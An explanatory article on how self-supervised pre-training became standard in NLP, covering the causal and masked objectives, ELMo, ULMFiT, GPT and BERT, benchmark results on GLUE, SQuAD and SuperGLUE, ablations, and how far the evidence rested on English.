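# Pre-training on unlabelled text as the standard method in natural language processing, and how far its evidence rested on English

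## What pre-training on unlabelled text is

Pre-training on unlabelled text is a way of building computer systems that handle language. Developers first train a neural network to predict words in a very large collection of ordinary writing, such as encyclopedia articles, novels and web pages. They then adapt it to a particular job, for example classifying film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Most of natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds such systems, adopted this method between 2018 and 2020, and the large language models behind today's chat assistants still begin with pre-training.

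A neural network is, roughly, a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training means giving it examples, measuring how wrong its output is (the loss), and changing each weight slightly to reduce the loss.

Before pre-training became standard, most training examples were labelled by people, who attached the right answer to each input. They might mark a review "negative", or tag every name in a sentence as a person or a place. Unlabelled text has no such answers attached. Labels cost money, and some require a trained linguist, so Collobert and Weston (2008), in *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, wanted to learn from raw text that anyone could collect free from the web. Ten years later, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues started from the same problem in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the OpenAI paper behind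 the first GPT model.

Pre-training uses far more text than the labelled datasets for individual tasks contain. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pre-trained Google's BERT model on 3.3 billion words of English, then tested it on a range of downstream tasks (tasks to which developers apply a pre-trained model). Eight of these had between 2,500 and 392,000 labelled examples each. At a generous 50 words per example, the largest set would hold about 20 million words, well under 1% of the pre-training text.

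Plain text can be used in place of labelled data because it already contains the answers a model is trained to predict. For example, a model can be trained to predict the next word after "The service was poor, but the food was", a sentence that the NLP researcher Sebastian Ruder used in The Gradient's *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived* (2018). The right answer is whatever word the writer put next, so nobody has to annotate the text. This is self-supervised learning, in which "the labels come from the data itself", as the computational neuroscientist Friedemann Zenke said in Quanta Magazine (2022).

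### Predicting the next token

Before any of this can happen, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, the units that the network actually processes. A token may be a whole word, a punctuation mark or a piece of a word. BERT's tokeniser, which has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, splits "flightless" into "flight" and "less". (The same sentence may need more tokens in one language than in another.)

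Causal language modelling, the kind GPT uses, goes through the tokens from left to right and predicts each one from those before it. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, write the probability of a whole sequence of $N$ tokens as a product:

$$p(t_1,\dots,t_N)=\prod_{k=1}^{N}p(t_k\mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

This is an identity of probability theory and involves no approximation. The approximation comes in when a network has to estimate each factor, usually from a limited number of preceding tokens. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average loss per token:

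$$L_{\text{causal}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log_2 p(t_k\mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the network gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the average is 2 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, here $2^2=4$. This means the network's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice between four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Most papers use natural logarithms instead of bits, which changes the loss (to 1.39 here) but not the perplexity, since $e^{1.39}$ is about 4.

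Perplexities can't be compared directly when models predict different texts or different units of text. Radford and colleagues report 18.4 for GPT on a corpus of books, and Peters and colleagues report 39.7 for their model, ELMo, on a different corpus. The lower figure doesn't mean that GPT predicted English twice as well, because the texts differed and GPT predicted pieces of words, whereas ELMo predicted whole words. Comparisons of perplexity across languages have the same problem.

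### Predicting hidden tokens

A causal model uses only the context to the left of each word. This is a handicap in a sentence like "The bank was steep and muddy", where the words that settle the meaning of "bank" come after it. Simply giving the network the context on both sides doesn't work, because in a network with several layers, information about each word leaks back to its own position and makes the prediction trivial.

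Devlin and colleagues got around this by hiding some of the tokens and training BERT to recover them. If $M$ is the set of positions chosen for prediction and $\tilde{t}$ is the text after tampering, the masked objective is:

$$L_{\text{masked}}=-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\log p(t_i\mid \tilde{t}_1,\dots,\tilde{t}_N)$$

The training program picks 15% of the token positions at random. It replaces the token with a special blank symbol at 80% of these positions, replaces it with a random token at 10%, and leaves it unchanged at the other 10%. If the program picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", the network usually gets "my dog is" followed by a blank, sometimes a sentence such as "my dog is apple", and sometimes the original sentence. In all three cases, the network has to predict "hairy".

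On a sequence of 512 tokens, the longest BERT handles, the program picks about 77. Of those it blanks about 61, swaps about 8 for random tokens and leaves about 8 unchanged. The other 435 or so serve as context and add nothing to the loss. A causal model gets a prediction to learn from at almost every one of the 512 positions, so masking extracts fewer lessons from each pass over the text, and Devlin and colleagues did find that BERT took slightly longer to converge. (Only the last tenth of BERT's training steps used sequences this long. The rest used 128 tokens, of which the program would pick about 19.)

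Devlin and colleagues did not blank out all 77 because the blank symbol never occurs in a downstream task, and they worried that a network trained only on blanks would be badly prepared for text without them. When they tested using blanks every time, accuracy on a sentence-pair task after fine-tuning was 84.3%, against 84.2% under the mixed rule. The mixed rule helped more in finding names with the network's weights held fixed, where it scored 94.9 against 94.0. The 80/10/10 split, which many descriptions of BERT repeat, is therefore a fairly minor detail.

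BERT was also pre-trained on a second task, deciding whether one passage followed another in the original document. The answers to this task also come from the text itself, so nobody has to label them.

### Frozen features, fine-tuning and prompting

Once the network exists, there are three main ways to put it to work.

One is to leave its weights alone and use its internal vectors as input to a separate model. ELMo works like this. It consists of two language models, one predicting forwards and one backwards, built from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, which take in a text one token at a time and carry a running summary along). For each token $k$ it produces a vector $h_{k,j}$ at each of three layers, and the downstream model receives a weighted mix:

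$$\text{ELMo}_k=\gamma\,(s_0h_{k,0}+s_1h_{k,1}+s_2h_{k,2})$$

The labelled data determine the scale $\gamma$, the weights $s_j$, which add up to 1, and everything in the downstream model. The language model stays frozen, which saves computation because a researcher can compute the vectors once and reuse them in many small experiments. For most tasks, however, Peters and colleagues gave the language model some extra training on text from the task's domain before freezing it.

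Fine-tuning continues the training of the whole network on labelled examples. Here is what happens to a single one in BERT, say the sentence "A tired plot and worse acting" with the label "negative". The tokeniser cuts it up and adds a special marker at the front. The pre-trained network turns the tokens into vectors, layer by layer, and in the smaller version of BERT the final vector at the marker, $C$, has 768 numbers. A new output layer $W$, with 768 weights for "positive" and 768 for "negative", turns $C$ into two probabilities:

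$$p=\text{softmax}(CW^{\top})$$

Softmax rescales the two scores so that they are positive and add up to 1. The output layer starts out random, so the first answer is more or less a guess. Suppose it gives "negative" a probability of 1/4. The loss is then 2 bits. The training program works out how much each weight contributed to the loss and slightly adjusts them all, both the 1,536 new ones and the 110 million from pre-training. The model would now give the same sentence a somewhat higher probability of "negative".

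Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 67,000 labelled examples from film reviews. They went through the examples three times in batches of 32, which comes to about 6,300 adjustments to the network, compared with a million in pre-training. Pre-training the smaller BERT took four days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. Starting from the pre-trained network, anyone could reproduce each fine-tuning result within an hour on a single Cloud TPU, the four-chip unit that Google rents out. That difference in cost is a large part of the method's appeal, because one group can pay for pre-training and everybody else can reuse the result.

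GPT's fine-tuning is nearly the same. Radford and colleagues used the vector at the last token instead of the first, because in a left-to-right model only the last position can draw on the whole sentence. They also kept next-token prediction as a secondary objective, at half weight.

In prompting, the user writes the task as text for the model to continue, and the model's weights don't change. Radford and colleagues tried an early version on film reviews. They added "very" to the end of each review and checked whether GPT gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. For exam questions, they chose the answer to which GPT gave the highest probability per token, given the passage and the question. They did this to find out what pre-training alone had taught the network, and their method was still fine-tuning. Most people now use language models by prompting them, though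 current models go through a good deal of post-training first.

### From word vectors to whole networks

Researchers had been transferring what models learned from unlabelled text to labelled tasks for a decade before 2018, when they began to transfer more of it.

Collobert and Weston transferred a table of word vectors. The first layer of their network looked up a short list of numbers for each of 30,000 common words, and they learned those numbers from 631 million words of English Wikipedia. The exercise wasn't next-word prediction. They cut the text into windows of eleven words, made fake copies with a random word in the middle, and trained the network to score each real window $s$ above its fake $s^w$ by a margin of at least 1:

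$$\max(0,\;1-f(s)+f(s^w))$$

After a week of this training on one computer, they used the table as the starting point for semantic role labelling, which means working out who did what to whom in a sentence. With vectors of 50 numbers, the share of words labelled wrongly fell from 17.33% to 14.30%. The network kept training on both tasks together, so that gain combines the benefit of starting from the table with the benefit of joint training. Still, joint training with a hand-built, labelled list of related words lowered the error less, to 15.17%.

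Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, worked on the same kind of table and made it much cheaper to learn. Their method, part of the software known as word2vec, uses each word $w_t$ to predict its neighbours up to $c$ places away, and maximises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\sum_{-c\le j\le c,\;j\neq 0}\log p(w_{t+j}\mid w_t)$$

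Without the deeper layers, a single machine could process more than 100 billion words in a day. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, produced similar vectors a different way, by counting how often each pair of words occurs close together in the whole corpus and fitting the vectors to the logarithms of those counts. They also put finished vectors online for anyone to download.

Both methods transfer one fixed vector per word, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution. Mikolov and colleagues acknowledged that the vectors ignore word order and that nobody could work out the meaning of "Air Canada" from "Air" and "Canada". Ruder objected that word vectors initialise only the first layer of a network. The network must still learn from the labelled data how to combine words into meanings.

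Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, transferred the whole network. They trained an LSTM on unlabelled text in one of two ways, either to predict the next word or to take in a document and then reproduce it (a sequence autoencoder). Then they copied all the weights into a classifier and fine-tuned it. For film reviews from the site IMDB they had 25,000 labelled training documents and 50,000 unlabelled ones, and the test errors came out like this:

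| What the classifier starts with | Test error |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 13.50% |
| word2vec vectors in the first layer | 10.00% |
| All weights, from next-word prediction | 7.64% |
| All weights, from the autoencoder | 7.24% |

(Elsewhere in the paper Dai and Le give 8.98% for next-word prediction. The ranking is the same either way.)

A second set of reviews, from Rotten Tomatoes, gives a cleaner comparison. Dai and Le trained on 7.9 million unlabelled film reviews from Amazon. Transferring only the word vectors learned from those reviews gave an error of 23.3%, while transferring the whole autoencoder gave 16.7%. The extra text was the same in both cases, so the improvement must come from transferring the whole autoencoder.

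The early results for predicting the next word were mixed. On Rotten Tomatoes, without the extra text, the network pre-trained that way had a slightly higher error rate than one starting from random weights (21.7% against 20.3%), and across the datasets the autoencoder was usually as good or better. The pre-training was also not general, since Dai and Le got their best Rotten Tomatoes result by pre-training on more film reviews. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) adopted the next-word version and reported that it helped on every dataset tried, but those were all classification tasks too. As Ruder noted, it was still unclear whether a single pre-trained language model could serve many different tasks.

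### "Unsupervised" and "self-supervised"

These papers use several names for the same procedure. Dai and Le, Radford and colleagues, and Devlin and colleagues all call the first step unsupervised, because no human supplies the answers. "Semi-supervised" usually refers to the two steps together, one without labels and one with them. A reviewer of Dai and Le's paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS complained that the title "Unsupervised Sequence Learning" was confusing, because the paper had no results on any unsupervised task. The published title has "Semi-supervised" instead.

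"Self-supervised" has since become the more common term for the first step. Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* calls the older term, "unsupervised", "ill-defined and misleading" because it suggests that there is no supervision at all. That seems right for language models. Every hidden word has a correct answer without an annotator having to supply it, and every wrong guess produces a correction, so the network gets far more feedback than any labelled dataset could give it.

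### Two claims about the recipe

The first claim to examine is that the evidence gave researchers good reason to start from a pre-trained model whatever the task. Few dispute that doing so is the default. The first volume of the current manuscript of *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), is titled "Large Language Models".

The second claim is that the early evidence came mostly from English, as some of the details above suggest. Collobert and Weston stripped the accents from letters and removed every paragraph that still contained non-ASCII characters. Dai and Le ignored non-English words and characters in one of their datasets. BERT's 3.3 billion words came from English Wikipedia and a collection of books.

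A method can become the default without being shown to be the best in every language. It becomes the default when enough people find that it works on their problems and can easily get hold of it. To show that it is the best in every language, someone would have to compare it with the alternatives in each one, and Ruder counted more than 4,500 languages with over 1,000 speakers. He expected pre-training to help with languages that the field had neglected, because it needs no labels. That expectation is reasonable, but pre-training needs plenty of plain text, which, as Ruder pointed out, is scarce for some languages.

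## The benchmark results that made pre-training the default

In 2018, researchers usually argued for a new language model by reporting its scores on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with an agreed scoring rule. Four pre-trained models (ELMo, ULMFiT, GPT and BERT) broke records on such tests that year. How much those records prove depends on what the tests measure and which systems held the earlier records.

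### SQuAD and GLUE

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, tests reading comprehension. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (*SQuAD*, 2016) paid crowdworkers $9 an hour to read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, write questions about them and highlight the answers, which produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. Each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. For example, one question about a paragraph on the weather is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the answer is "gravity".

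SQuAD has two scores. Exact match, as *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) defines it, is the percentage of predictions that match one of the reference answers exactly. F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision $P$, the share of the system's words that are right, with recall $R$, the share of the right words that the system found:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the right answer is "19 October 1512" and a system answers "October 1512", precision is 1 and recall is 2/3, so F1 is 0.8, while exact match is 0. Rajpurkar and colleagues got an F1 of 51.0 from a simple statistical model and put human performance at 86.8. The public leaderboard later used a higher human figure, 91.2.

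Every question in the original SQuAD could be answered from its paragraph, so the benchmark didn't test whether a system could detect an unanswerable question. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, therefore added more than 50,000 questions that look answerable but aren't. A strong system that scored 86 on the original version scored only 66 on the new one, SQuAD 2.0.

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) covers more ground. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, put together nine existing English datasets, all of them about single sentences or pairs of sentences:

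| Task | What the system has to decide | Labelled training examples |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 392,000 |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 363,000 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (adapted from SQuAD) | 108,000 |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is favourable | 67,000 |
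| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 |
| STS-B | How close two sentences are in meaning, from 1 to 5 | 5,700 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 3,500 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 2,500 |
| WNLI | Whether a pronoun refers to a particular noun | 634 |

Most tasks use accuracy or F1. CoLA uses a correlation on which uninformed guessing scores 0, so its scores look low next to the others. Researchers upload their system's predictions to a website that keeps some of the answers private. If a task has two measures, the website averages them first, then ranks the systems by a plain average over the nine tasks. Small tasks therefore count as much as large ones. WNLI has 146 test items and MNLI has about 20,000, so one WNLI item affects the final score as much as 137 MNLI items.

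GLUE's design favoured pre-trained models, which bring in knowledge from other data. Wang and colleagues deliberately included several tasks with little training data, expecting this to make separate models trained from scratch for each task uncompetitive. SQuAD lacks this bias because it has around 100,000 labelled questions of its own, so gains on it are stronger evidence for pre-training.

### ELMo and ULMFiT

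ELMo supplies frozen vectors to a separate model. Peters and colleagues took a strong existing model for each of six tasks and added the vectors to it:

| Task | Earlier best | Same model without ELMo | With ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 84.4 | 81.1 | 85.8 |
| Inference between sentences (SNLI) | 88.6 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| Who did what to whom | 81.7 | 81.4 | 84.6 |
| Which phrases refer to the same thing | 67.2 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
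| Finding names | 91.93 | 90.15 | 92.22 |
| Film reviews, five grades | 53.7 | 51.4 | 54.7 |

ELMo set a record on every task in the table, but the comparison with the same model without ELMo is more informative, because the ELMo vectors are the main difference. Some of the margins over the earlier records are tiny, and the one on SNLI is 0.1 points, less than the variation between runs. Two of the earlier records also belonged to systems that used pre-trained networks. The system for finding names used an earlier language model from the same group, and the one for film reviews used a network trained on translation.

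ULMFiT fine-tunes the whole network. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) first trained an LSTM to predict the next word in 103 million words of Wikipedia. They then continued the same training on text from the task, and finally trained a classifier on the labels. In this last stage they trained only the top layer at first and added the lower layers one at a time, because updating all the layers at once can erase what the network learned earlier.

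Howard and Ruder's test errors were lower than the best earlier results on all six datasets. The error fell from 5.9% to 4.6% on IMDB film reviews, where Dai and Le's best had been 7.24%, and from 6.57% to 5.01% on sorting news articles by topic. The gains were smaller on the other datasets, such as five-grade Yelp reviews, where the error fell from 30.58% to 29.98%. Howard and Ruder summarise this as an 18–24% reduction in error "on the majority of datasets", though only three of the six fall in that range. These results came from averaging the predictions of two models, one reading forwards and one backwards. A single model had an error of 5.3% on IMDB, an improvement of about 10% rather than 22%.

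ULMFiT also reduced the number of labels needed, which matters more than a point or two of accuracy to anyone who has to pay for them. With 100 labelled film reviews, it did as well as a network trained from scratch on 10 times as many. When also trained on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many labelled reviews.

However, all six datasets involve classifying a text. Howard and Ruder thought that question answering and inference might need new ways to pre-train and fine-tune.

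### GPT and BERT

GPT handled both a few months later. Radford and colleagues fine-tuned one network on 12 datasets and beat the best earlier result on 9 of them. The biggest gains in points were in judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA, 35.0 to 45.4) and in choosing the right ending for a short story (77.6% to 86.5%). On questions from English exams for school pupils, the best score rose from 53.3% to 59.0%. GPT did not match the best earlier results on RTE, MRPC and SST-2. It scored 56.0% on RTE, a task with two possible answers. RTE and MRPC have only a few thousand labelled examples each, so pre-training did not guarantee success when labels were scarce.

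GPT also raised the overall GLUE score from 68.9 to 72.8. The system with 68.9 was already using ELMo, so this was a contest between two kinds of pre-training, and it can't tell us how far pre-training as such improves on doing without it. (Wang and colleagues give that ELMo system 70.0 in a later version of their paper, which would shrink GPT's lead to 2.8 points.)

BERT followed in October 2018. Devlin and colleagues trained it in two sizes, with 110 million and 340 million parameters, and compared both with GPT and with the best systems before GPT:

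| Task | Best before GPT | GPT | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 80.6 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| MNLI, other genres | 80.1 | 81.4 | 83.4 | 85.9 |
| QQP | 66.1 | 70.3 | 71.2 | 72.1 |
| QNLI | 82.3 | 87.4 | 90.5 | 92.7 |
| SST-2 | 93.2 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| CoLA | 35.0 | 45.4 | 52.1 | 60.5 |
| STS-B | 81.0 | 80.0 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| MRPC | 86.0 | 82.3 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
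| RTE | 61.7 | 56.0 | 66.4 | 70.1 |
| Average | 74.0 | 75.1 | 79.6 | 82.1 |

(GPT seems to lose on STS-B here because Devlin and colleagues used a different correlation measure from Radford and colleagues, who report 82.0.)

The first column collects scores from different specialist systems. GPT beat these scores by only 1.1 points on average. BERT beat them in every row, including the tasks with hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, where GLUE's bias towards models with outside knowledge should matter least.

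On SQuAD, seven BERT models combined reached an F1 of 93.2, against 91.7 for the best rival and 91.2 for humans. The models had extra training on TriviaQA, another labelled set of questions. A single BERT with the same extra training scored 91.8, and Devlin and colleagues found that leaving out TriviaQA lowered F1 by at most 0.4 points. On SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, a single BERT raised the best score from 78.0 to 83.1, compared with 89.5 for humans. On SWAG, a test of choosing the most plausible next sentence, BERT scored 86.3%, against 78.0% for GPT and 59.2% for a system with ELMo.

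### Why BERT has two GLUE scores

Devlin and colleagues give BERT's official GLUE score as 80.5, but the average in their table is 82.1, mainly because the table leaves out WNLI.

WNLI is flawed because some sentences appear in both its training set and its development set (the examples researchers use to check a model before the final test) with opposite labels, so a model that memorises the training examples will get the matching development examples wrong. When Devlin and colleagues were writing, every trained system on the leaderboard had scored below the 65.1% that comes from always giving the more common answer. They therefore submitted that answer for every WNLI item, and left the task out of their own table to be fair to GPT.

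The two averages also weigh the other tasks differently. The table counts MNLI's two rows separately, whereas the website merges them into one score. If we merge them and add WNLI at 65.1, the larger BERT's average drops from 82.1 to 79.7. The remaining 0.8-point gap to the official 80.5 comes from QQP, MRPC and STS-B, where the website uses two measures and the table shows only one. The 80.5 is therefore comparable with other systems' official scores, and the 82.1 only with other averages from the same table.

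### SuperGLUE

The top score on GLUE soon passed the 87.1 estimated for non-expert humans, reaching 88.4 by July 2019. Many of the same researchers built a harder successor, described in *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). *SuperGLUE* reports that scores on the old benchmark rose from 63.7 for the best simple system using only word vectors to 66.5 with ELMo, 72.8 with GPT and 80.2 with BERT (slightly below the 80.5 in BERT's own paper).

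Part of the final gains came from WNLI, one of the nine tasks. Researchers found a way to generate extra training examples for it, and accuracy rose from 65.1% to 90.4%. That increase added 2.8 points to the overall score, more than twice the margin over humans.

SuperGLUE (2019) has eight tasks, with training sets from 250 to 101,000 examples. The tasks include answering yes/no questions from Google users, choosing the more likely cause of an event, and telling whether a word such as "board" means the same thing in two sentences. The score is again a plain average across tasks. To choose the tasks, Wang and colleagues asked the field for proposals and received about 30. They used a BERT-based system to judge whether the suitable ones were hard enough, and dropped those that were too easy for it.

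BERT scored 69.0 on the finished benchmark and humans 89.8. A baseline that averaged the GloVe vectors of the words in each text scored 44.3, below the 47.1 for always giving the most common answer. BERT failed on one task, working out what a pronoun refers to, which had 554 training examples. It scored slightly lower there than always giving the most common answer would have. Pre-trained systems passed the human estimate for the whole benchmark in January 2021.

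### Why researchers switched

Scores alone don't explain how quickly people took up the method. It was also much less work.

ELMo needed a specially designed network for each task, whereas GPT needed hardly any redesign because Radford and colleagues reformatted each task's input to fit the network. For natural language inference, they joined the two sentences into one sequence with a separator between them. For similarity, where the sentences have no set order, they ran both orders and added the resulting vectors. For multiple-choice questions, they attached each possible answer to the passage and question, and compared the scores.

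BERT's approach to SQuAD shows how little a new task could require. The network reads the question and the paragraph together and produces a final vector $T_i$ for each token. Fine-tuning adds only a "start" vector $S$ and an "end" vector $E$. The probability that the answer starts at token $i$ is

$$P_i=\frac{e^{S\cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S\cdot T_j}}$$

and the end works the same way. BERT's answer is the stretch from $i$ to $j$ with the highest $S\cdot T_i+E\cdot T_j$, provided that $j$ doesn't come before $i$. In the larger model, each of the two vectors has 1,024 numbers, so the task adds 2,048 new parameters to 340 million old ones. For SQuAD 2.0, "no answer" is simply a stretch that starts and ends at the special marker in front of the text. BERT gives a real answer only if its score beats that one by a set margin.

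GPT's pre-training took a month on 8 GPUs (graphics processors, the usual hardware for neural networks), whereas many earlier systems had trained on one. "Luckily, this only has to be done once", OpenAI wrote when it released the model. The teams behind ELMo, ULMFiT and BERT also put their trained weights online. Fine-tuning BERT took at most an hour on a Cloud TPU (about 30 minutes for SQuAD), or a few hours on a GPU.

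Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning the larger BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran it several times and kept the model that did best on the development set. This was still far easier than designing a new network.

In mid-2018, Ruder predicted in The Gradient that within a year practitioners would probably be downloading pre-trained language models instead of word vectors. The papers that followed suggest he was about right. Devlin and colleagues already described pre-training as "an integral part of many language understanding systems". In 2019, Wang and colleagues called the combination of self-supervised learning and adaptation the "unifying theme" of recent progress. Aßenmacher and Heumann, in *On the comparability of pre-trained language models* (2020), wrote that recent work had "successfully established the concept of transfer learning in NLP" and that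 BERT was "a reference point for everything that came thereafter", though they also wrote that most researchers still turned to pre-trained word vectors. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), the field had come to treat the GLUE and SuperGLUE benchmarks as "a general marker of progress".

### From fine-tuning to prompting

Fine-tuning still requires a labelled dataset and a separate copy of the network for each task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI researchers tried to do without both. Their model, GPT-3, is a causal language model with 175 billion parameters, about 1,500 times as many as the first GPT.

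They relied on few-shot prompting alone, which means putting a few solved examples into the prompt. To classify film reviews this way, a user might write out a few reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a new review for GPT-3 to label with its next word.

GPT-3 was sometimes competitive with the best fine-tuned systems, though it still struggled on some datasets. The GPT-3 paper also warned that when a model is trained on so much of the web, its training text may include the test questions. But the results were good enough for many users, because they could try a new task in minutes without collecting a dataset or training anything.

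Prompting replaced much of the fine-tuning once done for individual tasks. This made pre-training more important, since almost everything the model could do now had to come from it. Developers have since added a long second stage, post-training, in which they train the network to follow instructions and use reinforcement learning to reward good answers, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from this second stage, but it still requires a pre-trained network. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had taught a model, R1-Zero, to reason by reinforcement learning without any worked examples first, but it had started from a network pre-trained on trillions of tokens.

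### Objections to the benchmark evidence

Aßenmacher and Heumann objected that the record-breaking models differed in too many ways at once. They collected what the developers had disclosed, and estimated the computation in petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work for a machine that does $10^{15}$ operations per second):

| Model | Parameters | Pre-training text | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULMFiT | 33 million | 0.18 GB | unknown |
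| GPT | 117 million | under 13 GB | 0.96 |
| Smaller BERT | 110 million | 13 GB | 0.96 or 2.24 |
| Larger BERT | 340 million | 13 GB | 3.84 or 8.96 |
| XLNet (2019) | 340 million | 126 GB | 44.8 |

BERT has two estimates because it's unclear which generation of chip Google used. Aßenmacher and Heumann concluded that nobody could fully separate the contributions of architecture, text and computation, because all three were changing together.

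BERT's lead over GPT on GLUE can't be credited to masked language modelling alone. The larger BERT scored 7.0 points higher than GPT in the table above, but the smaller BERT, which is about GPT's size, scored only 4.5 points higher, so the other 2.5 points came with the bigger network. Some of the 4.5 points may also be due to training data, because BERT was trained on about four times as many words as GPT.

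This is a serious objection to ranking the pre-trained models against each other, but a much weaker one to the claim that pre-training helps. ELMo's results are the best evidence for that claim among the headline results, because the same model improved on all six tasks once it had the vectors. Experiments that remove pre-training and keep everything else fixed are even better evidence.

Another worry is that systems could pass the tests without understanding the text. The crowdworkers who wrote the SNLI inference examples fell into habits, such as using a negation whenever they needed a contradiction. Ruder reported in The Gradient that a model could get about 67% of SNLI right by reading only the second sentence of each pair. Guessing among the three answers would get about a third right.

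Models also pick up shortcuts that involve both sentences. One is assuming that a sentence implies any string of words inside it. "The judge behind the lawyers resigned" contains the words "the lawyers resigned" but doesn't mean that they did. In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen built a test set called HANS to expose such shortcuts. BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, failed on most of the examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

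These shortcuts are not reason enough to dismiss the benchmark gains. Systems without pre-training learned from the same labelled examples and could use the same shortcuts, so the shortcuts don't by themselves explain why the pre-trained systems were ahead. They would explain it only if pre-training made a network better at finding shortcuts, which is possible. The shortcuts do clearly undermine the comparison with humans.

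GLUE comes with a set of diagnostic examples that helps here. Wang and colleagues wrote 1,100 of them by hand and checked that models looking at only one of the two sentences did no better than chance. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfection is 100, their best system in 2018, which used ELMo, scored 28. By mid-2019, Wang and colleagues reported in the SuperGLUE paper, the figure had risen to 42, while humans scored 80. Pre-trained models had therefore made real progress on examples without the easy giveaways, but they were only about halfway to human performance at the very moment when they passed humans on GLUE itself. (These examples concentrate on difficult constructions, so a low score doesn't mean that a system would do equally badly on ordinary text.)

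The last complaint, which Linzen made in 2020, is that leaderboards favour whoever can train the largest network on the most text. He wanted researchers to compare models after pre-training on the same, moderate amount. SuperGLUE's rules support his argument because they let entrants use almost any public or private data. Wang and colleagues themselves attributed the gains on GLUE partly to "ever-increasing model capacity, compute power, and data quantity". XLNet, which passed estimated human performance on GLUE, used about ten times as much text as BERT and at least five times as much computation.

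Someone who just wants the best available system has no reason to mind if a network is better because it is bigger. The complaint matters more to someone choosing a method for a language with little text, who can't make up for a less efficient method by adding another 100 GB of text.

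## Controlled experiments on what pre-training contributes

The systems that broke records in 2018 and 2019 differed from their rivals in architecture, size and training text as well as in pre-training. To separate these factors, researchers run ablations, experiments that remove or change one component and keep the rest fixed. The most direct ablation trains the same network twice on the same labelled examples, once from random weights and once from pre-trained ones.

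### The same network with and without pre-training

Radford and colleagues did this with GPT on eight of the GLUE tasks. Without pre-training, the average score fell from 74.7 to 59.9.

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, ran the same test at Google on T5, a network with 220 million parameters. Like GPT and BERT, T5 is a Transformer, a type of network that repeatedly mixes a weighted average of the other tokens' vectors into each token's vector. It handles every task by turning one text into another. To judge whether one sentence follows from another, for example, it takes in both and writes "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". For pre-training, a program removed 15% of the tokens from English web pages, and T5 was trained to write the missing ones.

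Here are both networks on the same eight tasks:

| Task | Labelled examples | GPT without | GPT with | T5 without | T5 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 392,000 | 75.7 | 81.8 | 68.0 | 84.2 |
| QQP | 363,000 | 65.5 | 70.3 | 81.9 | 88.7 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 71.2 | 88.1 | 75.7 | 90.5 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 84.0 | 91.3 | 80.6 | 92.7 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 18.9 | 45.4 | 12.3 | 53.8 |
| STS-B | 5,700 | 30.9 | 82.0 | 72.6 | 88.0 |
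| MRPC | 3,500 | 79.4 | 82.3 | 81.4 | 92.1 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 53.8 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 76.3 |

(The GPT scores come from the test sets and the T5 scores from the development sets, so each network is only comparable with itself.)

Pre-training helped both networks on all eight tasks. GPT's average gain is higher than its typical gain because two tasks, STS-B and CoLA, account for about two thirds of the total. On the other six, GPT gained 6.7 points on average.

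The table does not show that pre-training matters most where labels are scarcest. GPT gained only 2.2 points from pre-training on RTE, the smallest dataset, and 6.1 on MNLI, the largest. T5 gained 16 points on MNLI, so even 392,000 labelled examples did not make up for the lack of pre-training.

The two networks differ most on STS-B, where, without pre-training, GPT scored 30.9 and T5 scored 72.6. This may be because Raffel and colleagues trained T5 on all the GLUE tasks at once, so it could learn about English from roughly 950,000 labelled examples, whereas GPT had only the 5,700 from STS-B.

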